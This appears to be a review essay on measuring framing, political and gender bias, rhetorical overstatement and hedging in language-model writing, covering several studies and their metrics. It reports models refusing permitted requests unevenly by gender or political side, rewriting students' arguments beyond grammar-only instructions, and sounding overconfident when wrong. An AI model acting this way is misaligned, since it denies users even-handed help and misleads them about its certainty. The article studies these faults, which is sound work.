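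| False statement | "Surveys suggest that nine in ten office workers feel the same." |
| Tone | "Oh no, you poor thing! Surveys suggest that four in ten office workers feel the same." |
| Political position | "The law should make employers pay for standing desks." |

The version with the new emphasis keeps every fact in the original but presents tiredness as the employer's problem. Taking a political position is also different from slanting the evidence, and a text can do either without the other.

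### Codebooks and readers' ratings

A codebook is a fixed list of frames with instructions for recognising each one. For the Media Frames Corpus, published by Dallas Card and colleagues in 2015, annotators assigned passages of news articles to 15 broad categories, such as economics, morality, and health and safety. A fixed list lets researchers compare coverage of different issues, but categories like these identify an argument's subject without showing which side it supports. An article about immigrants filling vacancies and one about immigrants lowering wages both count as economic. An annotator would probably also give the same health label to the original standing-desk reply and the version about the employer.

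Readers can instead rate the direction of a slant. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Because both groups saw it, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan. But readers judge slant against their own idea of the middle, and their ratings don't identify which words or omissions produced it.

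### Framing changes in summaries

A summary must leave things out, so comparing it with its source can show which aspects a model drops. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of media interviews and Amazon reviews with the originals. Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and the small model Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Categories like these measure something close to tone, so they can miss changes of emphasis. If a source complained about a car's price and the summary complained about its safety, both would be classed as negative and no change would be counted.

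Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, used a broader definition. They asked whether one-sentence summaries of BBC articles imposed an interpretation through emphasis, omission, evaluative wording or blame. In one example, the human summary named the donkey, water buffalo and goat meat that a study had found in South African burgers and sausages. The model's summary added a "growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals" but omitted the types of meat, which explained the scandal.

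Three OpenAI models labelled 15,499 summaries from 27 systems by majority vote. Experts labelled 320 of them, with a kappa of about 0.6 against the models' labels. The experts saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had labelled as framed and in 16.3% of the others, so Pastorino and Moosavi corrected each system's rate accordingly:

corrected rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed

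By this measure, human summaries framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded those rates.

These systems are all old now, and the correction limits their scores to between 16.3% and 77.8%. The correction is also derived entirely from model-written summaries, so comparing them with human-written ones assumes that the labelling models make the same errors on both. House style may explain part of the gap, because models trained on BBC summaries had rates 8 to 19 points lower than their base versions.

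### Framing changes in revisions

When a model revises an essay, the writer's own draft is the standard of comparison. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021. Each student had received an expert's comments and written a second draft. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then revised the same first drafts with the same comments. Their instructions ranged from improving the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

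The researchers converted each draft to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and in a common direction, and the shift was noticeable even when the models were told to correct only grammar.

Two of the published examples show different kinds of change. One student summarised the arguments for and against the cars before coming out in favour of the cars. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the benefits but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect, which is emphasis framing. Another student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, under the grammar-only instruction, wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, deleted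 "perhaps" and still concluded that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's premise, so the conclusion no longer followed from it.

Embeddings can't distinguish these cases from each other or from a change of style. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. These changes would move an essay's embedding but might not change its argument. A count of changed conclusions would be easier to interpret.

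The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without a model. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

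### How paired requests work

Summaries and revisions have a source text for comparison, but most chatbot replies don't. A paired request supplies the missing comparison. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model writes differently to older people:

1. They write a set of requests and make two versions of each that differ in a single detail, such as "Write to my 30-year-old landlord about the broken boiler" and the same request with a 70-year-old landlord.
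2. They send each version in a separate conversation, with the same system prompt and settings.
3. They collect many replies, because a model's wording varies from one run to the next.
4. They remove any mention of age from the replies, shuffle them and ask judges to compare each pair without knowing which version is which.
5. They average the differences and compare them with those in *control pairs*, which are two replies to the same request.

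Without control pairs, researchers can mistake ordinary variation for a response to the landlord's age. A consistent difference shows that the age affected the reply, but not which reply is better or which is closer to what the model would write if the request didn't mention age.

### Persuasive messages for women and men

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) uses paired requests to study gender. The study had 150 requests for personal messages, such as asking a "female" or "male" co-worker to swap lunch shifts, and 150 for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience. Thirteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama and Qwen, wrote replies of two or three sentences.

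GPT-4o compared each pair on 19 categories, including Aristotle's three appeals, warmth, directness and politeness. It gave scores from −3 (much more in the second text) to +3 (much more in the first), then scored the pair again in the opposite order:

difference = (score with the woman's text first − score with the man's text first) ÷ 2

If the judge scores a pair +2 and then −1, the difference is 1.5 in the direction of the woman's text. A judge that always adds a point to whichever text comes first would give +1 both times, and the difference would be 0.

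The pattern was similar across the models. Texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite, emotional and focused on relationships. Those for men were more direct and focused on goals, with more appeals to reason. Word counts from Llama 3.3 give an idea of the size of the difference:

| Word | Set | Uses in texts for women | Uses in texts for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | Messages | 12 | 3 |
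| hey | Messages | 16 | 32 |
| bro | Messages | 0 | 7 |
| family | Arguments | 62 | 32 |
| understand | Arguments | 33 | 5 |
| freedom | Arguments | 14 | 35 |
| innovation | Arguments | 2 | 27 |

Human readers also noticed the pattern. Seven volunteers compared Llama 3.3's messages, and 11 paid workers compared its arguments. They judged only which text sounded warmer and which sounded more practical, not all 19 categories. They picked the texts written for women as warmer and those written for men as more practical significantly more often than the reverse, but agreed little on individual texts. The difference is therefore a tendency across many messages that a recipient would be unlikely to notice in one.

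The judge's results probably didn't depend only on gendered words like "sister". When Pauli and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones, the pattern across the 19 categories hardly changed (correlation 0.99). The human comparison of arguments is harder to interpret because 98% of the arguments for women and 73% of those for men contained gendered words.

The prompts probably enlarged the differences. The system prompt described the model as a skilled rhetorician "who knows how to persuade different target groups", and the requests for arguments also named a target audience. The results therefore apply to models that were encouraged to tailor their messages, and a plain request might produce smaller differences. The judge was also instructed to avoid scores of zero where possible, which can turn trivial differences into measurable ones but doesn't explain why they so often point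 in the same direction.

Pauli and colleagues add up the sizes of the average differences in all 19 categories to get a total gender gap for each model. GPT-5's gap for messages was significantly larger than GPT-4.1's. The total ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation would produce a gap above zero even for two sets of replies to identical requests. Control pairs of identical requests would show how much of the gap is random.

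GPT-5 also refused 85% of the requests for arguments aimed at women, compared with 69% of those aimed at men. The team excluded GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 from the analysis of arguments because these models had high refusal rates, so the main scores leave out this gap, one of the clearest differences in treatment.

### Two developers' tests of political bias

Political tests vary the slant of the request. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded every reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

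- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing without a good reason.

The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score 0. Bias appeared mainly in replies to emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. That asymmetry may come from the particular questions, which differ in more than their slant. For instance, the charged liberal question on the US border is about children dying, while the charged conservative one is about sending in the military.

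OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the estimate is a poor guide to how common bias is in political replies. If one reply in 100 were political, nearly 1% of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares the two replies to each of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, one request might ask for arguments for Democratic healthcare policies and the other might ask for arguments for Republican ones. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether both replies are similarly helpful in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies.

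| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect these scores, so the table compares differently configured products as well as models. Two equally one-sided essays could also score high, so Anthropic separately measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1's replies did so most often, in 46% of cases.

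When GPT-5 also graded the pairs for even-handedness, it agreed with Claude on 92% of individual judgments, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar test. These percentages are less impressive after a correction for chance. If both graders called 90% of pairs even-handed, which is close to the average score in the table, their kappa would be only about 0.56. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked.

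### Equal help with unequal rhetoric

A model can help both sides and still write about them differently. Phan and colleagues tested this with 50 pairs of roughly corresponding topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. In one pair, GPT-5.5 declined to make a blanket attack on Islam "or any religion" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements. Given the same request about Christianity, it listed ten charges against the religion. A user who saw only one of these replies would have no reason to suspect a double standard.

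GPT-5.5 also served as the judge. It scored each pair for rhetorical symmetry, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and unrepresentative examples, and scored each reply for helpfulness. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on some of the same models:

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Helpfulness | Rhetorical symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 73% | 41% |
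| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 79% | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 72% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 52% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 98% | 95% | 62% |

The figures for rhetoric are low partly because the test is stricter. A judge checking for 38 faults will find more than one with a shorter list, and Anthropic had warned that adding criteria makes any model less likely to pass. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the percentages.

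Phan and colleagues' second measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", is an average over single replies, so it does not measure whether a model helps both sides equally. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helps with every left-wing topic and partly helps with every right-wing one scores 75%, the same as a model that fully helps with half the topics on each side and partly helps with the rest.

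Measuring both rhetorical symmetry and helpfulness is still useful because a model can make its rhetoric symmetrical by hedging everything, or make itself helpful by adopting the user's slant. Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt improved its rhetorical symmetry but reduced its helpfulness by about as much.

### The search for a neutral frame

Pastorino and Moosavi use the label "not framed", which implies that a text can report an event without a frame. This is hard under Entman's definition, because every summary selects something. Listing all the facts would not solve the problem, because one of them has to come first, as the survivors do in "200 people would live and 400 would die".

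A more modest possibility is that each model has a stable middle position between the two sides. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clash of Languages* with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. The researchers trained a small classifier to separate the passages for and against, then used it to place the responses to neutral requests on the scale between them. The *neutral point* is the average position of those responses.

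The neutral point moved considerably. Using a different language shifted it by 0.28 units on average, while using a different model shifted it by only 0.09. Replacing one neutral word in the request with another, such as "about" with "regarding", shifted it by 0.16. 88% of the variation was between passages that shared a model, language and topic and differed only in the wording of the request.

Some of the language effect may come from the translations, because every model received the same translated phrases. The classifier is also imprecise on single passages, where its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the human raters. It did better on averages for whole topics. Even so, a middle position that shifts when "regarding" replaces "about" is too unstable to serve as a universal standard of neutrality.

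The midpoint also depends on which extremes are chosen. In their consistency training, Phan and colleagues rewarded replies that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one example is more extreme than the other, the midpoint moves towards it. They acknowledge this problem and add that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus view.

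Some frames are still better than others. The summary that named the donkey meat was more informative and less slanted than the one about a scandal. Researchers can defend such comparisons without identifying a perfectly neutral summary.

### Whether both sides should receive equal treatment

Symmetry is an attractive standard because researchers can check whether a model applies the same rules to both sides without deciding which side is right. Checking for symmetry also detects bias that users can't see, since each caveat or change of emphasis may be reasonable in its own reply. Anthropic adds a moral argument that a model fails to respect people's freedom to reach their own conclusions if it argues more persuasively for one side.

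The main objection is that the evidence may favour one side. Some of Anthropic's requests are for research that supports a claim, and its grader checks whether the evidence in both replies is similarly strong. If 20 good studies support one claim and two weak ones support the other, an accurate model will fail that test. It could pass by exaggerating the weak studies or leaving out most of the good ones.

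Amayuelas and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to tell bias from a difference in the evidence. Using a grading procedure based on Anthropic's, they found unequal treatment in 14.5% of 12,318 pairs, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. When the treatment was unequal, it favoured the case for the stated position 11.5 times as often as the case against. The positions included "environmental policies" and "gender policies", and a model may have found better arguments for some of them. The replies arguing against a position also contained more hedges, which could reflect bias or appropriate caution about weaker claims. Weaker evidence is less of a justification for refusing, because a model can present a weak case and explain that it is weak. The models refused to argue against a position 2.9 times as often as they refused to argue for one, though three of the 11 models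 accounted for most of those refusals.

One solution is to make the evidence equal by design. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries, and compares the results with control pairs. Two Qwen3.5 models showed the largest differences between countries. They rejected the premise of a scenario for only one of the two countries in 22% and 14% of pairs, compared with at most 3% for the other models. Because the scenarios were legally equivalent, the strength of the case is much less likely to explain these differences.

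Another solution is to judge each reply against a source. *Polistemics* (2026) tests how well models convey the positions of German and Dutch political parties. A model can describe two parties with equal accuracy even if one has a far better case. With good information, scores for individual German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The gaps grew when the information was poor, and in the worst case Qwen scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others.

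The right standard therefore depends on the request. If two users each ask for a campaign speech, they should get equal effort and equally vigorous prose. If they ask whether a policy reduced crime, they should get the same answer, even if it disappoints one of them.

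## Rhetorical strength apart from content and evidence

Two replies can report the same finding with different degrees of boldness. Boldness is hard to measure from a text alone, because the content may justify it. If a chatbot writes that standing desks transform working life, the sentence could be a fair summary of dramatic results or an inflated account of weak ones. Counting bold words can't distinguish the two cases, because the wording is identical.

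Researchers have answered this problem with two concepts. *Rhetorical strength* is how boldly a text presents a given body of content, judged with that content held fixed. *Overstatement* is the extent to which a claim's force exceeds the evidence for it. Suppose a trial found that people with standing desks were slightly less tired. Here is how some invented summaries would fare if the trial had been small or very large:

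| Summary | 40 workers in one office | 40,000 workers in 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
| "In one trial, people with standing desks were slightly less tired" | Fair | Understated |
| "Standing desks reduce tiredness" | Overstated | Fair |
| "Standing desks transform working life" | Badly overstated | Overstated |

The summaries increase in rhetorical strength from top to bottom in both columns, whatever the size of the trial, but whether a summary overstates the evidence depends on the trial.

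### Thirty other versions of the same abstract

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, measured the rhetorical strength of abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers. They define a stronger style as one that widens a paper's implications by generalising its results and emphasizing their novelty and impact. A weaker style narrows the implications by stating conditions, limitations and links to earlier work. To hold the content fixed, they compare each real abstract with others that someone could have written for the same paper:

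1. GPT-4o-mini extracts the methods, experiments and results from the full paper, without the surrounding narrative.
2. A language model writes 30 abstracts from this material, each in the role of a different persona. Their length stays within 15 words of the original's.
3. GPT-4o compares the real abstract with each of the 30 and picks the one that overclaims more.
4. A statistical model converts the wins and losses into a score.

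If a paper has spectacular results, its persona abstracts are spectacular too, so its real abstract scores high only if it is bold compared with them.

The personas range from an overly cautious statistician to named researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. Qiu and colleagues also had some of them summarise the team's own paper, and two of these summaries describe the same analysis differently. The sleep-deprived PhD student writes that rhetorical strength "significantly predicts citations and media attention". A mid-career academic who has suffered harsh reviews calls it "positively associated with downstream attention" and warns readers to be careful with the result.

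Only the methods and results are held fixed, not every claim in the abstract. A persona that predicts a technique will work in new settings adds a claim as well as changing the tone. GPT-4o isn't given the methods or results when it compares two abstracts, so it could mistake an invented finding for a bold style. If the extraction missed an important result, an author who reports it accurately may look boastful next to personas that weren't given it.

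#### From comparisons to scores

The statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every text a strength, π, such that

P(A beats B) = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A has a 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% chance of winning. The published score is the natural logarithm of the strength, so A scores 1.10 and B scores 0. The chance of winning depends only on the gap between scores, so a text that scores 1.10 points above another always has a 75% chance of beating it.

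Qiu and colleagues scored the personas before any real abstracts. They compared all 435 possible pairs of personas on 20 papers each, a total of 8,700 comparisons, and found the strengths that made the observed results most likely. The mid-career academic scored −3.93, the cautious statistician −1.84 and the Hinton persona 2.03. By the formula, the Hinton persona should beat the statistician about 98% of the time. (The personas are a language model's imitations, so their scores reveal nothing about how the real people write.)

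Each real abstract is then compared once with each of the 30 personas. If an abstract wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite, because a larger number always fits a perfect record better. Against a persona with a strength of 1, a strength of 9 gives a 90% chance of winning, 99 gives 99% and 999 gives 99.9%. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a *prior*, an assumption about which scores are plausible before the results are in. Their prior is a bell curve, which penalises extreme scores, so the score stops rising when the penalty outweighs the small improvement in fit. For example, if all 30 personas scored 0 and the bell curve had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a perfect record would give a score of about 2.4. The highest and lowest scores therefore depend partly on the choice of prior.

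Once the personas' strengths are fixed, an abstract's score depends only on how many comparisons it wins. Beating the statistician and losing to Hinton counts the same as the reverse, and 30 comparisons can produce only 31 different scores. These scores are still finer-grained than those from asking GPT-4o to rate overclaiming from 1 to 10, which gave most papers a 2 or a 3.

### Conference papers from 2017 to 2025

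Qiu and colleagues applied the method to 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They also checked the judge, GPT-4o, against 42 people with computer science degrees. The readers' majority choice matched GPT-4o's on 88% of 69 pairs. Only 24 of those pairs included a real abstract, but the papers' scores are based entirely on comparisons that include one.

To test whether the choice of personas mattered, the researchers repeatedly split the 30 at random into two groups of 15 and scored every paper with each group. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.89, so the order of the papers depends little on which personas are used. GPT-4o judged all the comparisons, so any bias in how it rates boldness would affect both sets equally.

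Rhetorical strength had almost no correlation with peer reviewers' scores for the papers (−0.015), but it did predict citations. An abstract one point higher on the scale had about 25 more citations on average, after adjustment for reviewers' scores, subfield and year. A one-point higher score from reviewers went with about 89 more. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reviewers read the whole paper while other people often read only the abstract. Bold wording may not be the cause of the extra citations, though. Authors may write more boldly when their work is useful to more people, which reviewers' scores measure only roughly. Well-known laboratories may also write bold abstracts and attract citations for other reasons.

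#### Whether writing tools caused the rise after 2023

Average rhetorical strength fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to authors' use of language models. They sorted 2,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by rhetorical strength, then used a method by Weixin Liang and colleagues to estimate how much of each group's text a model had written. The estimates ranged from 9.0% in the group with the weakest rhetoric to 20.9% in the group with the strongest, and the correlation between rhetorical strength and estimated model-written text across the ten groups was 0.90.

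Two checks make it unlikely that the method mistakes bold human prose for a model's. For papers from 2017 to 2023, the estimates were below 1% in every group, including the boldest. Among the persona abstracts, all written by a model, bolder personas did not receive higher estimates. The team also found restrained personas much harder to produce than bold ones. About two-thirds of the personas wrote more boldly than the human authors, even though the prompt asked for abstracts that were "not too promotional".

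These findings make it plausible that writing tools contributed, but they don't establish how much. The correlation is between ten group averages, so it doesn't show the variation among papers within each group. Neither the correlation nor the yearly trend is adjusted for subfield. Computer vision and other applied fields have bolder abstracts than theoretical fields do, and if authors in applied fields also use writing tools more, the same correlation would appear even if the tools changed nothing.

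The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the tools contributed. The mean score rose by 0.41, from about −0.97 for 2017 to 2023 to −0.56 for 2024 and 2025. The personas' mean is 0, so a typical model-written abstract is about one point bolder than an older human one. If models had written 15% of the recent abstracts, the average estimate, and people had written the rest as before, the mean would have risen by about 0.15 (0.15 × 0.97), roughly a third of the actual rise.

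That share is probably too low. The method estimated on average that a model had written 57% of the persona abstracts, when a model had written all of them. Scaling up the 15% to match gives 27%, which would explain a little under two-thirds of the rise. The rest could come from authors who ask a model for bolder prose than the average persona's, from people imitating what they read, or from stronger competition for attention. Comparing authors' drafts before and after a model edited them would be a more direct test.

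### Claims that go beyond their evidence

The counterfactual method ranks versions of a text but doesn't show where on the scale overstatement begins. Even the boldest of the 30 abstracts might be fair if the paper's results are very strong, while the most cautious might still claim too much if the experiment is broken.

To find overstatement, researchers have to compare claims with evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models searched the rest of each paper for relevant passages, figures and tables, then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They then scored each claim again with the peer reviews included, and these scores were slightly more critical on average. Two experts rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the automatic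 scores was 0.62 after correction for chance. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

James and colleagues illustrate the scores with a published paper about embeddings, which represent texts as points in a space. Its experiments found that training tends to move embeddings towards the centre of the space. The researchers reworded one of its claims and kept the evidence fixed:

| Claim, shortened | Overstatement |
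|---|---|
| "We formally prove" that training makes embeddings converge at the centre | 0.85 |
| Analyses indicate a "consistent" inward movement that "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.60 |
| "We find" that the space is directed towards the centre during training | 0.20 |
| "Our observations suggest" that this movement is one of several dynamics | 0.10 |

The scores fall in a sensible order, but the claims differ in content as well as tone. The top claim is false because the paper contains no formal proof, and the bottom one asserts less than the others. Exaggeration in practice also often changes both what a sentence claims and how confident it sounds. A test of style alone would use claims with the same scope, such as "We find" and "We show beyond doubt" before the same clause.

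A chatbot with access only to a paper's abstract could also overstate the paper's main result, even if it copies the abstract's wording faithfully. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Papers generally stated it more boldly in their abstracts and conclusions than in their discussion sections, except in the social sciences and humanities.

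### Elaborate wording and empty hedges

Most chatbot replies have no methods section to serve as evidence. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, looks instead for a mismatch within the text, between its rhetorical devices and its markers of uncertainty. The study covers 225 argumentative texts: 75 by expert writers, 75 by non-experts and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the human texts date from before ChatGPT's release. A language model marked these features:

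| Feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rhetorical devices (10 types) | Three parallel items, rhetorical questions, self-corrections |
| Genuine stance markers (4 types) | "may", "probably", "judging by the biopsy results", "we measured" |
| Performed hesitancy (2 types) | "admits no easy answers", "from a certain perspective" |
| Argument structure (4 types) | Ending on an open question, settling the matter too early |

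Performed hesitancy sounds thoughtful but doesn't identify what is uncertain or why. Distinguishing performed from genuine hesitancy is useful, but the distinction depends only on wording. "May" counts as genuine even if the writer has no reason for doubt, and "certainly" also counts as genuine because it shows a degree of commitment.

#### The three formulas

Let r, g and p be the numbers of rhetorical devices, genuine markers and performed markers per sentence. *Form-meaning divergence* should be high when a text combines elaborate rhetoric with empty hedging:

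divergence = r × p ÷ (g + 1)

The *genuine-to-performed ratio* leaves out the rhetorical devices:

ratio = g ÷ (p + 1)

*Device entropy* measures how evenly the devices are spread. Bakhshi divides the text into K windows of up to 50 words and calculates the share of all devices, s, that falls in each window:

entropy = −Σ (s × log₂ s) ÷ log₂ K

The result is 0 if all the devices are in one window and 1 if every window has the same number. Bakhshi expects experts to concentrate devices where they are needed in the argument and models to scatter them by default.

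An essay of 100 sentences with 20 devices, 25 genuine markers and 10 performed ones has r = 0.20, g = 0.25 and p = 0.10. Its divergence is 0.20 × 0.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.016, and its ratio is 0.25 ÷ 1.10 = 0.23. If, for simplicity, the essay has only four windows, with 10, 5, 5 and 0 devices, the shares are ½, ¼, ¼ and 0, and the entropy is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

Because the formula multiplies r by p, it detects a particular kind of pompous vagueness but gives any text with no performed hesitancy a divergence of 0, however bold the text is. Bakhshi's example of overblown prose begins "Without question, sleep deprivation impairs attention" and later calls the consequences "nothing short of profound". It contains no performed hesitancy, so an essay written entirely in that manner would get the best possible score despite its overclaiming.

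Bakhshi interprets a ratio above 1 as meaning that genuine markers outnumber performed ones. But because the formula adds 1, a text can exceed that value only if it has more than one genuine marker per sentence. The experts' average ratio was 0.27, even though they used five times as many genuine markers as performed ones.

#### What the texts contained

| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
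|---|---|---|---|
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Device entropy | 0.666 | 0.697 | 0.753 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Groups of three per text | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Texts that end on an open question | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

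The separate counts are more informative than the combined scores. Models used groups of three nearly twice as often as experts, asked fewer than half as many rhetorical questions, and used twice as much performed hesitancy as either human group. The published ratio places models between experts and non-experts, but dividing the average rates directly gives about 5 genuine markers per performed one for experts, 3 for non-experts and 2 for models. Models and non-experts switch places because the published ratio includes an added 1.

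The models' higher entropy fits Bakhshi's expectation that they scatter devices evenly. Entropy also tends to rise with the number of devices used, since five devices can't fill forty windows. This effect may not matter much here, because the published counts for three types of device add up to almost the same total for experts and models.

Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models on the combined scores and concluded that the pattern holds for language models in general. With only 12 to 31 texts per model, the study could easily have missed real differences.

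The prompt is a more serious difficulty. It instructed the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human writers had no such instructions. A model that has to show uncertainty about free will in 1,500 words may well write that the question admits no easy answers, or end by leaving it open. Bakhshi argues that the uncertainty instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, so that ordinary model prose would contain even more. But it could just as easily have increased it, and Bakhshi credits the same instruction with raising the number of genuine markers. Running the prompts again without that instruction would show which effect it had. Bakhshi also did not systematically check the model's annotations against human ones, and telling genuine from performed uncertainty is difficult.

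### Confident wording and correct answers

Whether a claim fits its evidence is a separate question from whether it is true. If a chatbot writes "the trial suggests that the drug works", it may be describing the trial accurately even if the trial was fraudulent and the drug is useless. If it writes "the drug certainly works" after reading about a single patient, it overstates its evidence even if later trials prove the drug effective. Comparing these sentences with their sources would reveal only the overstatement, and comparing them with the facts would reveal only the falsehood.

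Researchers compare wording with the facts by asking questions with known answers and scoring how confident each reply sounds. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had crowd workers rate the confidence of thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small program to predict the ratings. They used two measures. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If 60 answers sound 90% confident and 75% of them are right, and another 40 sound 50% confident and half of them are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. *AUROC* is the chance that a correct answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that is right 70% of the time and says "probably" in every answer could have a calibration error near 0, but its wording would not help anyone find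 the wrong answers.

These are some of the results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Calibration error, plain question | Calibration error, asked to hedge when unsure | AUROC, plain question | AUROC, asked to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

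The three models sounded far too confident when given only the question, and asking them to hedge when unsure helped all of them. GPT-5 mini's high AUROC may partly reflect refusals, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when computing AUROC but excluded it from the calibration error.

More recent evidence also shows a weak link between hedging and accuracy. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions in full and again with a crucial detail missing. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed at the rest. They got 52% of those guesses wrong, compared with 39% of their answers to the full questions, but hedged their wrong answers about equally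 often in both cases.

Of the wrong answers, 75% had no hedge, and the AUROC was 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%). Almost all the unhedged errors were plain statements, and only 2% of wrong answers used words like "definitely". The system prompt called for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

Models that reason at length before answering also tend to sound surer than their results justify. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, rated how decisively such reasoning was worded, from 0 to 1. A small DeepSeek model's wording was rated 0.83 on competition mathematics, where it got 63% of the answers right, and 0.68 on a set of expert questions, where it got 6% right. The comparison is imperfect because the ratings cover every step of the reasoning, and a wrong answer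 can follow many correct steps.

#### Wording and the model's own confidence

A model's wording can also fail to match its internal confidence, which researchers estimate from the probabilities it gives to words or from how often it repeats an answer when asked again. Wording can match this confidence even when the answer is wrong, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time and states it without hedging.

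Gani and colleagues found that reasoning training can change a model's wording without a matching change in its confidence. After such training, a small Qwen model hesitated and questioned itself in words, and its decisiveness on science questions fell from 0.96 to 0.58. However, one measure of its internal confidence stayed above 0.9.

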